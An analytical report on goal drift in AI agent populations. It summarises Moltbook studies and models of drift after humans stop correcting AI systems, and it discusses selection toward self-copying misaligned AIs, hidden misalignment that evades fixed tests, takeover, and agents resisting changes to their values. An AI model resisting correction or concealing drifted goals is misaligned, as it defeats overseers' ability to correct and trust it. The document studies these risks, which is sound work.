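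Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to estimate how much the agents did by themselves. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, on Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a fairly regular rhythm, which a human breaks by prompting it. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

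Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the agents that started them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous.

Timing is only indirect evidence of human influence, and Li's measure may overstate the human share. The security breach closed the site for 44 hours mid-period. An agent that posted every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap among its 21 intervals, would have a CoV of about 1.5. Unless the calculation left out that gap, some agents that nobody had touched counted as human-influenced. Li usefully checks the measure against the period after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted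 in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But 36.9% is well below the 54.8% in the main count, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

Humans influence even agents that post on a regular schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that regularly promotes Crustafarianism may be following its owner's instructions.

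*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that their posts only weakly matched their declared personas, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. After a post received many upvotes from other agents, its author posted more and moved further from its persona. Populations of agents could plausibly drift this way, as peer approval replaces the owner's description. This drift was in what agents wrote about, though, and few of them had a goal precise enough to depart from.

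*Form Without Function* (2026) separates the effects of the platform's instructions from those of the models. When the platform imposed hard limits, the volume of posts and comments changed overnight, but agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same, which the paper attributes to the underlying models. If that is right, changing a population's rules will not remove traits its members share through their weights.

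Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, had the longest record, nearly five months, and analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. Over the weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and slightly more like those of other agents. To measure variety, they turned every post into a vector of length 1 that represents its content, then took the average of an agent's n vectors for the week. If c is the mean similarity between two of the posts, the length R of that average satisfies

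R² = c + (1 − c)/n

This is again the formula for averaging drifts, with similarity in place of correlation. Posts on unrelated subjects largely cancel out, while similar posts add up.

A minority of agents stayed varied. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that these agents' owners tended to supply material from their own lives and interests and to change it when the output became repetitive. Owners who do this probably differ in other ways too, so the study can't show that their input was the cause. If it was, a population without humans would lose variety faster, and its members' behaviour would become more correlated. Earlier studies had found that Moltbook's agents kept their individual differences and settled on no shared norms, but the slight convergence that Lai and colleagues report may take months to appear.

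### When no human can correct them

Humans were in charge of every population described so far. Much of the concern about goal drift is about populations in which AI systems have taken control, or humans have handed it to them, and nobody outside can correct them any longer. Even if such a population never drifted from its original goals, those goals could be terrible.

One reason to expect goals to wander is that small errors compound. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if an AI modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct, it is practically certain to go wrong, because each change has its own chance of failure. If that chance is q, the goal survives n changes with probability (1 − q)^n. For a billion changes, this is 37% if q is one in a billion and below 0.01% if q is ten times larger.

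Selection could change a population's goals even if no individual agent ever changed. In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned AI uses some of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. While humans decide which systems run, they can give an advantage to those that help. Suppose humans have stopped doing this, helping reduces an AI's growth by 5% per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems then falls to about 0.95^50, or 8%, of its starting value within one human generation.

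This result requires some self-directed systems to be present at the start. Without any, the population settles on its least aligned type, at least until some change produces a worse one. The model also includes an opposing force. Copies that share weights and computers can all fail together, and if humans preferentially restore the systems that helped them, helping improves a system's chance of being restored. That force depends on AI needing human help to recover, which a population in full control presumably wouldn't need. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

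Catching drifted agents may not solve the problem either, because those that escape detection remain. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect the drift. The aligned share fell only logarithmically with the number of steps, because selection removed the fast drifters first. When the starting population contained few slow drifters, more hidden misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

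Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still reasons in a mostly benign way, even though its developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest. They also see a weakness in their own analogy with entropy. If alignment is a rare and specific state that random changes would destroy, then so is hidden misalignment, and it is unclear why drift should lead from one to the other. A reply to their post argues that damage to a model's later training would move it back towards its original state of imitating text, which would cause incoherent bad behaviour but no coherent bad goal.

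Goals could also shift through what *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls intrinsification, in which an agent that regularly gathers money or influence to do its task comes to value them for their own sake. Tomasik writes that a future AI may well be a society of interacting parts with no single goal to preserve.

One argument that agents' goals would remain stable is that agents have an incentive to protect them. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and faces an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent has a strong reason to prevent this change because it would be disastrous by the agent's present goal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) predicts that updates might reinterpret an AI's goals, but also that the AI would resist a change in its values.

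*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how an institution made of AI systems could keep its goals from drifting. Error correction can preserve a digital description of a goal almost perfectly, however long the institution lasts. For hard decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could reset ordinary workers often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A majority vote among systems with different backgrounds would remove drift that is effectively random. Human institutions can do little of this because they cannot return people to an earlier state of mind.

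Each of these methods has a limit. Error correction protects the stored description, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. Voting helps only with uncorrelated errors, so if the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.1, 10,000 voters are no better than about ten independent ones. Discussion before the vote may make this worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option and the facts only one agent knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If only one agent in a group noticed drift, it would face the same difficulty.

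Yudkowsky's compounding argument has a weakness too, since it treats every failure as permanent. Suppose that a share u of the sound agents drifts each month and that somebody restores a share v of the drifted ones. The drifted share eventually settles at

u / (u + v)

With u at 1% and v at 50%, about 2% of the agents are in a drifted state at any time. If v is zero, all of them eventually drift. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who repairs the agents once humans stop, and whether the repairers have drifted in the same direction as everyone else.

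Whether one institution is in charge also matters. Finnveden and colleagues assume one with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could largely prevent the selection in Lo and Zhao's model by deciding which systems get copied. Competing systems would have less freedom. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, expects that competition would make even AIs with well-protected values drift. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people have solved the alignment problem first, and explicitly leave out what happens after an AI takeover. A population that had escaped human control might lack the agreed goal and trusted copies that an institution designed by humans to be stable would start with.

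### Conditions that nobody has observed

The closest real cases each lack something important:

| Setting | Correction from outside | Successors | Real power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Operators set goals and steer | New models join with their own notes | Emails, websites, small sums of money |
| Moltbook | Owners edit and prompt their agents | Not studied | Mostly posts |
| Anthropic's software conflicts | None for up to four hours | None | Control of a test server |
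| TerraLingua | None during a run | Yes, each agent lives at most 100 steps | None |

TerraLingua comes closest to leaving a population to itself. Its AI observer doesn't intervene, and populations in the standard version lasted at least 16 full lifetimes on average. But every newborn agent ran on the same unchanged weights, so each generation began with the dispositions the developer had trained into the model, however much the texts on the ground had changed. Each birth was in effect a partial reset.

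AI systems without human overseers would presumably train their own successors, so their weights could change along with their notes. Hardly anyone has studied the two changes together. Clymer and colleagues ran a small test of drift under further training. Llama 70B barely changed, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell.

No one has yet observed a population of models that can recognise a threat to their goals and act effectively against it. In Agents of Chaos, Ash could not even protect its own memory file from an impostor. The agents in Lo and Zhao's model don't reason, and Lo and Zhao note that more capable systems might anticipate selection and deliberately adapt to it. Such systems might keep their goals far better than today's agents do, but they might equally use the same ability to hide a goal that had already changed.

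Some simpler comparisons are missing even for small groups. Ng and colleagues, who built the MicroVerse simulation, hypothesize that agents give up their moral limits because of scarcity and not merely because time passes. They also hypothesize that a sudden shock removes limits that would survive a gradual rise in pressure. They had not completed either comparison when they published.
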